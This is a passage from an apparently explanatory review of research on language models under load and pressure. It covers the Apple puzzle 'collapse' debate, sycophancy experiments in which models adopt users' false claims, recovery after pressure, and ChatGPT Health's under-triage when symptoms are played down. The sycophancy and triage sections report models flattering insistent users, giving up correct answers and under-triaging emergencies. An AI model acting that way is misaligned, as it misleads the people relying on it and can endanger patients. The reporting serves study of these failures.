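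The age of the models also limits the conclusion. Patel and colleagues had finished the main experiments by January 2025, almost a year and a half before the paper appeared. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only "slight" improvements. Neither round included a model released in 2026. The CogBattery results from July 2026 show that conflict still causes errors in many open-weight models, but they do not show whether the newest commercial models collapse on a list of 40 words.

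### Strong memory and weak control

If poor executive control causes the collapse, models should also do badly on other tests of that control, even when they remember the material perfectly. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found roughly this pattern in six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models repeated 50 digits in order almost without error, whereas people typically manage about seven. When the task was to remember items while checking equations, the models scored between 92% and 99%, compared with about 53% for people.

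The models did much worse on the flanker test, in which the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the rest. In BBCBB, for example, the answer depends only on C. An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), reports nearly perfect accuracy when the surrounding letters were assigned the same response as the middle one, and 40% to 60% when they were assigned the other response. People score 93% to 96% on these conflicting strings. The models also did badly on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. They were right 27% to 44% of the time in the earlier version, while people usually score 70% to 80%.

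The flanker test has only two possible responses, so 40% to 60% is about what guessing would produce. De Langis and colleagues point out that the models may not have understood which letter was in the middle. Hou and colleagues used arrows instead of letters, and asked only whether the middle one pointed left or right. In that version, conflict raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The weakness in control therefore depends heavily on how the test presents the conflict.

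The models' strength in memory may also be partly an artefact. People hear or see each digit once, but a model still has the whole list in its context when it answers, so repeating it is closer to copying than to remembering. The models did worse when copying was not enough. Accuracy on reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% for Qwen2-7B to 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. In CogBattery, which included much smaller models, the models averaged 61% accuracy on reversing three digits, compared with 96% for people.

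Psychological categories such as memory and control may not describe models well. Hou and colleagues tested whether a model's scores on some tasks could predict its scores on others in the same category. The categories predicted scores no better than random groups of tasks of the same size. A low Stroop score is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail a different task that requires ignoring distracting information.

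De Langis and colleagues tried two small reasoning models, whose written reasoning helped on the flanker test but not on card sorting. This may be because a flanker problem contains everything needed to solve it, while card sorting requires the model to keep revising a rule over about a hundred turns.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) is about models that do write out their reasoning. In it, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and o3-mini. They wanted tasks that could become harder in small steps under fixed rules, and chose four puzzles:

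- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

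The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked whether the moves were legal and solved the puzzle. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as those with it, or better. Reasoning helped at intermediate sizes. On the largest puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to zero.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they approached the size at which they failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Models given a step-by-step algorithm for Tower of Hanoi still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence that the models do not develop general problem-solving skills.

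### How errors add up in Tower of Hanoi

Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. To move n disks, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then put the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1). The table shows this probability for three values of p.

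| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each new disk roughly squares the chance of success. This barely changes a chance near 100%, so 99% becomes 98%, but 60% falls to 36%, then 13%, then 2%. The result is a plateau followed by a steep fall, which looks like a collapse even though the model is equally reliable on every move. The plateau would disappear if the same results were plotted against the number of moves instead of disks.

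Compounding errors could therefore produce a collapse like the one Apple reported, but they don't explain all the results. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted ten disks, its first mistake often came at around move 100, which suggests about 99% of its moves were right. At that rate, it should have solved only 73% of five-disk puzzles, yet its accuracy on them was almost perfect. Its reliability per move therefore seems to have fallen as the puzzle grew.

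The same model went wrong after about four moves in some River Crossing puzzles and failed to solve a version that needs only 11, so the number of moves can't explain the failures. A likely reason for the difference is that Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise with a repetitive solution, whereas River Crossing with several pairs requires more search and is probably rarer in training data. Compounding errors don't explain the shorter reasoning either, because independent slips wouldn't make a model write less.

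### Objections and replies

Alex Lawsen responded within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. Lawsen objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles need more moves than a model can write in one reply. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 10,000 tokens for ten disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they were certain to fail from 13 disks onward. If a model works out the whole list of moves in its reasoning and then repeats it in the answer, even 12 disks are too many.

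The token limit does not explain failures at ten disks. Lawsen estimated the cutoff at seven or eight disks, but he assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, whereas writing down a list takes a fixed number of tokens per move. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it.

Some of its other points are stronger. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple team included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. Those zeros are meaningless, though the unsolvable puzzles do not explain the failures on smaller ones, such as the solvable puzzle with 11 moves.

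Lawsen also quoted a model that began to list the moves, then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. The drop in reasoning could therefore have another explanation, which is that a model may shorten its work on a task it recognises as a thousand repetitive moves because it has learned to avoid very long answers. The drop would then not mark the limit of what the model can work out. o4-mini may have done something similar when its response time dropped on the longest word lists. A tester could check this by telling the model that a full list is required and by rewarding complete answers in training.

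When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models produced one in under 5,000 tokens, so they could write out the method. But carrying out a method for thousands of steps is a different skill, and the Apple team had already found that supplying the algorithm made little difference. The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on whether an assistant can run the programs it writes.

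In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single reply had to contain all of it. The models still struggled at around eight disks, so output limits were not the whole problem. On River Crossing, the models handled more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. These large versions need a boat that holds at least four, and a repeating pattern of trips then works for any number of pairs. Their solutions are much longer than those of the puzzles Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, but probably easier to plan.

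By November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues had solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describes a system that asks a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contains the current position and the strategy, but not the earlier moves. The system requests each move repeatedly and accepts an answer only when it leads the alternatives by a set number of votes. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without a mistake, the system as a whole can make no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves.

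That success shows that GPT-4.1 mini, an old and inexpensive model, can supply the moves for a puzzle far beyond the size at which the models Apple tested scored zero, as long as each decision starts from a clean context and something catches the occasional error. It does not show that the model could write out the solution in one reply.

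## Users who keep repeating a false claim

When the property manager replies twice that the notice date is in June, the messages add pressure but almost no load. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer or endorse a position because the user insists. Researchers measure it by counting adoptions, the cases where the model accepts the user's answer. Plotting adoption against the number of pushes shows whether models keep their answer for a while before changing it or change it straight away.

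### An experiment with 13 kinds of pressure

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from eight developers on 200 questions, with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user first asked only the question, then pushed one answer over three more turns, each time more directly. The user said they were "pretty sure" of the answer in the first push and asked the model to confirm it plainly in the last. Two of the models repeated the conversations at maximum reasoning effort, bringing the total to 103,939 graded replies.

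The pushes came in 13 versions that shared the same core wording. Plain repetition used only that wording. Eight versions put a fallacious argument before it, such as a claim to twenty years of expertise, and four added a feeling, such as joy or despair.

Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the replies, and the main analysis uses only replies on which they agreed. Three people who had not seen the labels checked 120 of these replies, and the majority's label matched the models' label on 118. A conversation counted as an adoption if the assistant accepted the answer the user was pushing in its last reply but not in its first.

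| Type of question | Example of a pushed answer | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact that takes one lookup | The capital of France is Lyon | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, one clue refutes the answer | The Swede's colour is red | 6.4% |
| Puzzle, 4 to 16 clues refute it | The Dane's pet is a dog | 29.7% |
| Quantity that nobody knows | A certain galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | A position on abortion law | 13.1% |
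| Personal choice | A warm bath is better tonight than a slow walk | 77.0% |

The type of question mattered far more than the model or the kind of pressure. Yang and colleagues used all three factors to predict adoption of the false claim. Their prediction scored 0.523 for fit, where 0 is no better than assuming the same rate everywhere. Leaving out the type of question lowered the score by 0.485, leaving out the model by 0.139, and leaving out the kind of pressure by 0.009.

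In questions of personal choice, such as whether to take a bath or a walk, either answer is equally good, so the 77.0% adoption rate is not an error rate. But these conversations account for about 1,300 of the 2,453 adoptions in the main analysis, so an average over the whole experiment mostly reflects harmless agreement.

### How hard the claim is to check

Yang and colleagues explain much of the remaining variation by verification cost, the work it takes to check the user's claim. For a logic puzzle, they define it as the smallest number of clues that together rule out the claim.

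Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo live in flats 1, 2 and 3, numbered from left to right, and each has a different pet: a cat, a dog or a parrot. There are four clues:

1. Ana lives in flat 1.
2. Ben lives somewhere to the left of Cleo.
3. The dog does not live in flat 2.
4. Ana has the cat.

If the user insists that Ana has the parrot, clue 4 is enough to refute it, so the verification cost is one. If the user insists that Ben has the dog, refuting it takes three clues. Clues 1 and 2 put Ben in flat 2, and clue 3 rules out the dog there. All three are needed. Without clue 1, Ben could live in flat 1 with the dog, and without clue 2, he could live in flat 3 with it. Without clue 3, the dog could be in flat 2. Verification cost is therefore a property of the claim rather than the puzzle, since it differs between two claims about the same three flats.

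Refuting the manager's claim about June takes only one clause, because clause 14 states the date. If the date depended on when the lease began, whether it had been renewed, how much notice it required and which days counted, refuting it could take four.

The experiment asked two questions about each of 12 puzzles, and the user kept repeating a false answer to each question. One false answer could be refuted with a single clue. Refuting the other took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues, and a solver program confirmed that no smaller set was enough. Every model adopted the false answer more often on the harder question than on the easier question about the same puzzle, by 7.3 to 43.1 percentage points depending on the model. Averaged over the models, the adoption rate rose from 6.4% when one clue was enough to 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed.

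Some models' curves rose steeply within that range.

| Clues needed to refute the answer | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 66.7% | 63.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B stayed near zero up to eight clues, then reached 29.7% and 31.8% at 12. Because the models' rates started rising at different points, the average rises more smoothly than the individual curves.

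These results resemble an abrupt breakdown, but each point above one clue comes from only three puzzles, which the researchers repeated with all 13 kinds of pressure. A model that always adopted the pushed answer on two of the three puzzles and never on the third would score 66.7%. The jump from four clues to eight may therefore reflect which few puzzles GLM-5.2 could solve. No puzzles had five, six, or seven clues, so the results don't show how steep the rise is.

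Puzzle size varied with the number of clues needed to check a claim. The claims that took four clues came from puzzles with three houses and five or six clues in all, while those that took 16 came from puzzles with seven houses and more than 30 clues. The one-clue claims came from puzzles of every size, which probably explains why both models in the table adopted more answers at one clue than at four. Comparing two questions on the same puzzle avoids this problem and is the better evidence that the number of clues needed matters.

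A set of algebra problems separates the difficulty of checking an answer from the difficulty of solving the problem. The problems had four, six or eight unknowns, so they took a lot of work to solve, but substituting the user's numbers into almost any one of the equations would expose the error. The eight models' average adoption rate was about 6%, close to the rate for one-clue puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna solved none of these problems before the user pushed, yet it accepted the user's solution in only 1.2% of its final replies, although it had accepted it at some point in 27.6% of the conversations.

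### Which push does the damage

Most adoptions (84.0% of the 2,453) began at the first push, while 9.3% began at the second and 6.6% at the third. About 11 in every 100 conversations ended in an adoption that began at the first push, and about one in 100 for each of the second and third. The decline was concentrated at the first push, with no sign of a late collapse at the third.

Questions about personal choices exaggerate how early models adopt the user's claim. In every model, at least 92% of adoptions on these questions began at the first push. Without these questions, roughly two-thirds of adoptions began at the first push, so the pattern remains but is much weaker.

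The shape could also arise if later pushes were no weaker than the first. Suppose a model gives in to 95% of pushes on a tenth of the questions and to 1% of pushes on the rest, however often the user has already pushed. The first push would produce 82% of the adoptions, the second 11% and the third 7%, which is close to what Yang and colleagues found. The first push would cause most of the loss because the model would give in on nearly all the vulnerable questions then, leaving few for later pushes. A tester can check whether later pushes are weaker or the questions differ in vulnerability by asking the same question in many separate conversations and seeing whether the chance of adoption changes from push to push.

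Counting only the last reply misses cases where a model gave in and then changed its answer again. The overall adoption rate was 13.2% at the last turn, but 16.5% when acceptance at any point is counted. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6 Luna on the harder puzzle questions, where it accepted the pushed answer at some point in 59.8% of conversations but in only 12.5% of final replies. A user who stopped after one push could have left with a wrong answer that the last-turn figure does not include.

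On questions with a known answer, the model returned to the right answer in only 23% of the cases where it withdrew a wrong one. In the rest, it gave a third answer or none, so accuracy can stay low even as the model adopts the false claim less often.

### Why forceful wording added little

Plain repetition produced 15.0% adoption. The fallacious versions averaged 12.9% and the emotional ones 13.2%, but adoption varied more among the individual versions than between these averages.

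| Argument added to the push | Adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone else agrees | 17.4% |
| The user has already acted on the answer for months | 16.5% |
| The user is an expert | 15.9% |
| None (plain repetition) | 15.0% |
| The model agreed earlier, which is false | 13.1% |
| Expertise and a false dilemma together | 11.7% |
| The point is already settled | 10.4% |
| It would be costly if the answer were wrong | 9.2% |
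| False dilemma: agree, or you don't care about helping | 9.1% |

Three arguments were slightly more effective than plain repetition, although the differences of one to two points may be due to chance. The false dilemma was clearly less effective, and combining it with an appeal to expertise was less effective than using the appeal alone.

The experiment did not test why the arguments failed to increase adoption. One possible reason is that every version contained the same direct push. If the push alone is enough in every case where a model would give in, adding an argument would have little further effect. A crude argument may also make the pressure easier to recognise, and developers train models to resist manipulation. That would explain why accusing the model of not caring lowered adoption and why claiming that everyone agrees did not. Testing the first explanation would require giving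 the model the argument without the push.

Wording can matter much more when the whole message changes. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) compared a standard one-message challenge with 12 others written independently by two people. With the new messages, adoption was lower on average by 13 points in Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29 in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the Qwen model, individual messages ranged from 22 points below the standard one to 8 points above it. Each comparison used only 23 to 37 questions, but differences this large mean that adoption rates depend on the script as well as the model.

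### Giving up an answer and not having one

Yang and colleagues call it a flip when a model accepts a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly, and deference when it had no better answer to give. They separated the two using the model's first replies, before any pressure. Each question appeared in 13 conversations, one for each kind of pressure. For each conversation, they counted the question as solvable if the model's first answer was right in at least 80% of the other 12, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%.

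On the harder puzzle questions, models adopted the user's false answer in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) when they could solve the question and in 114 of 321 (35.5%) when they could not. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1 of 80 conversations about questions it could solve and 13 of 24 about questions it could not. Most of the time that models appeared to give in to pressure, they were therefore following a confident user on a problem they could not solve.

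Answering correctly at first did little by itself to keep models from adopting the user's false answer. When models got an unsolvable question right on the first attempt, presumably by luck, they then adopted the user's answer in 38.6% of conversations, compared with 34.7% when they had been wrong from the start. An experiment that challenges every correct answer will include such lucky guesses and overstate how often models abandon something they know.

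This distinction would matter to the manager. An assistant that reads clause 14 and still switches to June is giving in to pressure. If it had instead missed the clause among 11 other leases, the problem would be load, and the manager's insistence would only determine which wrong date it gave.

### What more reasoning changed

If models mostly adopt a user's false claim on problems they haven't solved, a model that can solve those problems should adopt fewer false claims. Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

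| Harder puzzle questions | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved before pressure, no reasoning | 69.9% | 24.4% |
| Solved before pressure, maximum reasoning | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Adoption, no reasoning | 19.2% | 12.5% |
| Adoption, maximum reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At maximum reasoning, neither model adopted any answer the user pushed, in 548 and 648 conversations respectively. These totals include the easier puzzle questions and the algebra.

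The fall for Claude Sonnet 5 is smaller than the table implies. On 14 of the questions, mostly the largest puzzles and algebra problems, some of its replies ran past the 64,000-token limit, so the researchers left those conversations out. Among the conversations it completed in both settings, reasoning lowered adoption by 7.8 points instead of 19.2.

The experiment also does not show that a reasoning model resists pressure on problems it cannot solve, because at maximum effort the model solved almost all of them. With harder puzzles, it might adopt false claims again. Reasoning would then only have shifted the steep part of the curve, and a tester would find it again by making the claims harder to check.

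Reasoning had an inconsistent effect on questions with no verifiable answer. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the user's personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. A model's behaviour on personal choices and contested policy depends on how its developer trained it. Without reasoning, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's policy position in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%.

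### Whether models recover

A model that has accepted a wrong answer may correct it when the question comes up again, or may go on repeating it. Dutta and colleagues designed a procedure to measure this separately from the adoption itself:

1. The model answers a factual question and a paraphrase of it. Only questions it gets right both times go forward.
2. The user pushes a plausible wrong answer in up to four messages, which contradict the model, assert the answer confidently, insist on it and then appeal to authority.
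3. When the model first accepts the wrong answer, the researchers save the conversation at that point.
4. They start several separate continuations from the saved conversation. Each asks the question again, some of them after an edit to the history.

Every continuation starts from the same adoption of the false claim, so differences between them come from the edits or from the wording of the new question. The final question was the same in the comparisons of edited histories.

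Models that adopt wrong answers at similar rates can behave very differently afterwards. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the wrong answer on 95.8% of the questions it had known, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so on 92.5%. With the whole argument still in the conversation, the DeepSeek model then answered correctly in all 62 cases, while the Llama model did so in 24 of 300.

Editing the conversation history helped the Llama model a great deal. Dutta and colleagues took 46 conversations in which the model had adopted a wrong answer, asked each question again, and told it to disregard earlier claims.

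| What remained in the conversation | Correct answers out of 46 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything, including the pressure | 16 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

The model could still produce most of the facts, so the pressure had not made them unavailable. However, the exact counts varied between runs. With the full history, the model gave 16 correct answers across the 46 conversations in this run and 7 in an earlier run.

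Removing the history made no reliable difference in the Qwen and DeepSeek models that the researchers tested. They also ran the procedure on six larger models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. After 87 adoptions, these models answered correctly 79 times with the history in place and 75 times in a fresh conversation. Most of the evidence on failed recovery therefore comes from one small model.

To test whether timing matters, Dutta and colleagues also gave three small models the same set of pressuring statements, either spread over several messages or all together in the last one. Spreading them out clearly did more harm in only one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, which adopted the wrong answer 27.3 percentage points more often. The differences for Llama 3.2 3B (9.5 points) and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (−1.2 points) could each be due to chance. Even Qwen had no chance to argue back between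 messages, as it would in a real conversation, because the researchers had scripted the assistant's replies as fixed acknowledgements.

Starting a new conversation after every disagreement would be a poor remedy, because users are sometimes right. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that made two small models, whenever they reversed an answer, answer the question twice more in new conversations and keep the result only if the two answers agreed. Persistent false answers fell from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate test where the user's correction was right, correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations didn't include the correction. If the manager and the tenant had signed an amendment moving the notice date, an assistant with this rule would go back to 31 March.

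### Hysteresis in the conversation

In the human model of hysteresis, an athlete's performance stays low for a while after the arousal that caused the collapse has eased. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, looked for a similar effect in seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A user argued more and more insistently for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman measured the probability that the model gave the wrong option at each stage and compared it with the probability in a conversation without pressure. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning.

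| Model and test | No pressure | After pressure | After the request to ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 92.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 8.4% | 95.7% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |

The request nearly erased the effect in the last row but left much of it in the others. Shnaidman then compared several remedies across all 14 combinations of model and test, using a strict standard for full recovery. Asking the model to ignore the pressure and having the user admit the mistake each met that standard in 2 combinations. Telling the model to verify its answer met it in 3, replacing the conversation with a neutral summary met it in 11, and deleting the pressured part met it in all 14.

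The model is almost certain to recover once the false claims are deleted from the conversation, because it then receives nearly the same text as in a conversation without pressure. This suggests that its dependence on history comes from the text, not from a lasting state of the model. When the user only withdraws a claim, every earlier statement of it stays in the prompt, so the pressure remains, unlike the athlete's arousal, which does go down.

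To estimate the effect of each message, Shnaidman took the five combinations with the largest lasting effect and removed the pressure in stages, starting with the most insistent message. With all the messages in place, the wrong option's probability was 46 points higher than without pressure. Removing the strongest message reduced this increase to 41 points, and also removing the medium one reduced it to 28. The first and mildest message, a weak suggestion, therefore accounted for more than half of the lasting effect. This agrees with the front-loaded curve in the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested. However, the conversations also contained the model's own replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's earlier agreement.

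Whether a model repeats a false claim also depends on how the conversation history presents it. When Dutta and colleagues kept the user's assertions and the model's false answer in the conversation, two small models repeated the false answer in 70 of 167 cases. When they rewrote the claims as quotations labeled as unverified, the number fell to 13. The label works partly as a warning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assertion, but it suggests a remedy that leaves the rest of the conversation intact.

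Reliable evidence can have the same effect. Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added a block of trusted information, which raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. The information came from the test's own answer key, so this result is the best case. In real use, an assistant would first have to find such evidence and tell it apart from the user's claims.

### Studies in which every model gave way

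The 1.3% adoption on simple facts is hard to reconcile with the headlines about a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes how the researchers challenged correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das, in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, puts the models' initial accuracy, on neutral questions, at 90%.

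The studies conflict partly because they count different things. If a model counts as giving way when it changes even one answer, then all eight models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues gave way too, since each adopted some wrong answers to questions with a known solution. Accuracy also falls when a model becomes unsure or switches to a third answer, whereas adoption counts only switches to the answer the user pushed.

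The eight-in-ten figure in coverage of the climate report means that about 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, not that 80% of the challenged answers changed. It is close to the 84.0% in the other experiment. Fabricated evidence can't have caused most of the changes, since the user had not offered any by then.

The remaining difference probably lies in the questions. Judging a claim about climate science may require connecting several measurements, whereas knowing that Lyon is not the capital of France usually takes only one fact. Global Issues reports that even the strongest systems were right only 71% to 77% of the time when they judged whether evidence supported a climate claim. Some of the correct answers that the researchers challenged may also have been lucky guesses, which models give up easily. Comparing the studies properly would require measuring how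 well each model answers the same climate questions over repeated attempts before anyone disagrees.

*Study*, a University of Arizona news article about a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes tests of seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements that a user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics, which the researchers attribute to the models having less training data on them. This explanation fits the finding that models defer when they lack a reliable answer of their own.

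DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret those replies, so its ranking may reflect the scoring more than the model. Four of the seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. This looks more encouraging than Shnaidman's results, but the two studies tested different models, and a model given a second chance does not necessarily have to overcome a long argument for the wrong answer.

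The Arizona team also found that some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the team calls reverberation. When this happens, the model's score depends on when the conversation stops. On the harder puzzle questions, GPT-5.6 Luna often adopted the false claim during the conversation but rarely held it at the end, which suggests that newer models can waver too.

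### Long conversations

Real conversations can run far beyond four turns, and models may get worse over them for reasons unrelated to the user's insistence. But length alone explains little of the effect that Shnaidman measured. When a neutral conversation replaced the pressure, the probability of the wrong answer fell by only 0.7 points on average. Neutral conversation may even help a model recover. In one test by Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B answered 24 of 47 questions correctly right after adopting a wrong answer, and 33 of 47 after five unrelated exchanges.

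Long conversations do more harm when a model has to notice something without being prompted, as when GPT-4o stopped bringing up earlier facts in the longest conversations. Mistakes can also build on one another, as in the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite work by Laban and colleagues showing that models that go wrong early in a conversation rarely recover. An assistant that wrongly accepts June as the date in its second reply may go on to draft a letter to the tenant and a schedule of viewings around it. If the date is corrected later, those documents will still be in the conversation with the June date.

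Three pushes are also too few to show what a very persistent user could achieve. In the worked example above, a model gave in to only 1% of pushes on nine-tenths of the questions, a rate that is barely visible over three pushes. If that rate stayed constant, the model would have adopted the wrong answer on 26% of those questions after 30 pushes. If the model instead has a fixed response to each question, the curve would stay flat however long the user kept pushing. Only a test much longer than four turns could distinguish the two possibilities.

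## Medical triage with misleading context

A misleading cue can change an answer even if nobody insists on it. People who ask an assistant about their symptoms often mention what others think, and a friend's remark that it is probably nothing is a cue like the colleague's email about 30 June. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, can delay treatment. Over-triage sends people to a doctor or hospital when they could have stayed at home.

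In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. For each of the resulting 60 cases, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters:

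- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the correct answers using published guidelines. Half the cases were clear, with one correct letter, and half were edge cases, with two acceptable neighbouring letters.

Each case appeared in 16 conditions, combining four two-level factors. The patient was white or Black, and a man or a woman. Some prompts included an anchoring statement, in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and some mentioned a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. There were 960 responses in total, each in a new conversation. The anchoring statement is a form of pressure, and none of the four factors adds much load.

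### One patient in 16 conditions

In one case, a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes is very thirsty, slightly nauseated and urinating a lot. Blood tests show diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids, so the correct answer is D. The symptoms and test results are the same in every experimental condition, and only the description of the patient and whether the two statements are included change.

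The supplement to the paper quotes the five responses that chose C, which makes it possible to fill in all 16 results.

| Statements in the prompt | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | D | D | C | C |
| Symptoms played down | D | D | C | D |
| Barrier to care | D | C | D | C |
| Both | D | D | D | D |

The anchoring statement did not appear to worsen triage here. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in one of the eight conditions with the statement and four of the eight without it. Four of the five errors were for Black patients and one was for a white patient. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one about 28% of the time. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the results do not separate the effect of the wording from ordinary variation between replies.

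The blood tests seem to have mattered more. When given no measurements, ChatGPT Health chose D in all 16 conditions. In several of the five errors, it named ketoacidosis but described normal potassium or the patient's ability to sip water as reassuring. Accurate information can therefore weaken a correct judgement if some of it looks normal.

### Where the 52% comes from

In the headline result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). The 64 responses came from only four cases, covering two diagnoses. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the errors, and the ketoacidosis case with blood tests accounted for the other five.

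After a peer reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses to these cases. Including those responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither this rate nor the original one is an estimate of how many real emergencies the product would miss, because that depends on how often each kind occurs. The reviewer also pointed out that the 16 variations rarely changed the answer, so the study was not really 960 separate stress tests.

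The paper describes an inverted U in accuracy, which might suggest the Yerkes-Dodson curve. But its horizontal axis is clinical urgency. These are the results for the clear cases:

| Correct answer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A, monitor at home | 35% |
| B, within weeks | 93% |
| C, within 24 to 48 hours | 77% |
| D, emergency department | 48% |

The correct answer changes from row to row along with the patient, so urgency is not a form of load. Any system that favours the middle options would produce this shape, and Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret their result that way. The shape is therefore not evidence that models do best under a moderate workload, as people do in some accounts of stress. The fall at the urgent end also depends on which emergencies they chose. With the four textbook emergencies included, accuracy on D rises to 83%, above accuracy on C.

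### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

In the other prominent result, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that recommendations in the 30 edge cases differed from baseline more often with the anchoring statement. The recommendation differed from the one for the same case in its baseline form in 32 of 240 responses with the statement (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without it (3.3%).

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20%, for example, corresponds to odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another. From the counts above, it is

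(32/208) / (8/232) = 4.5

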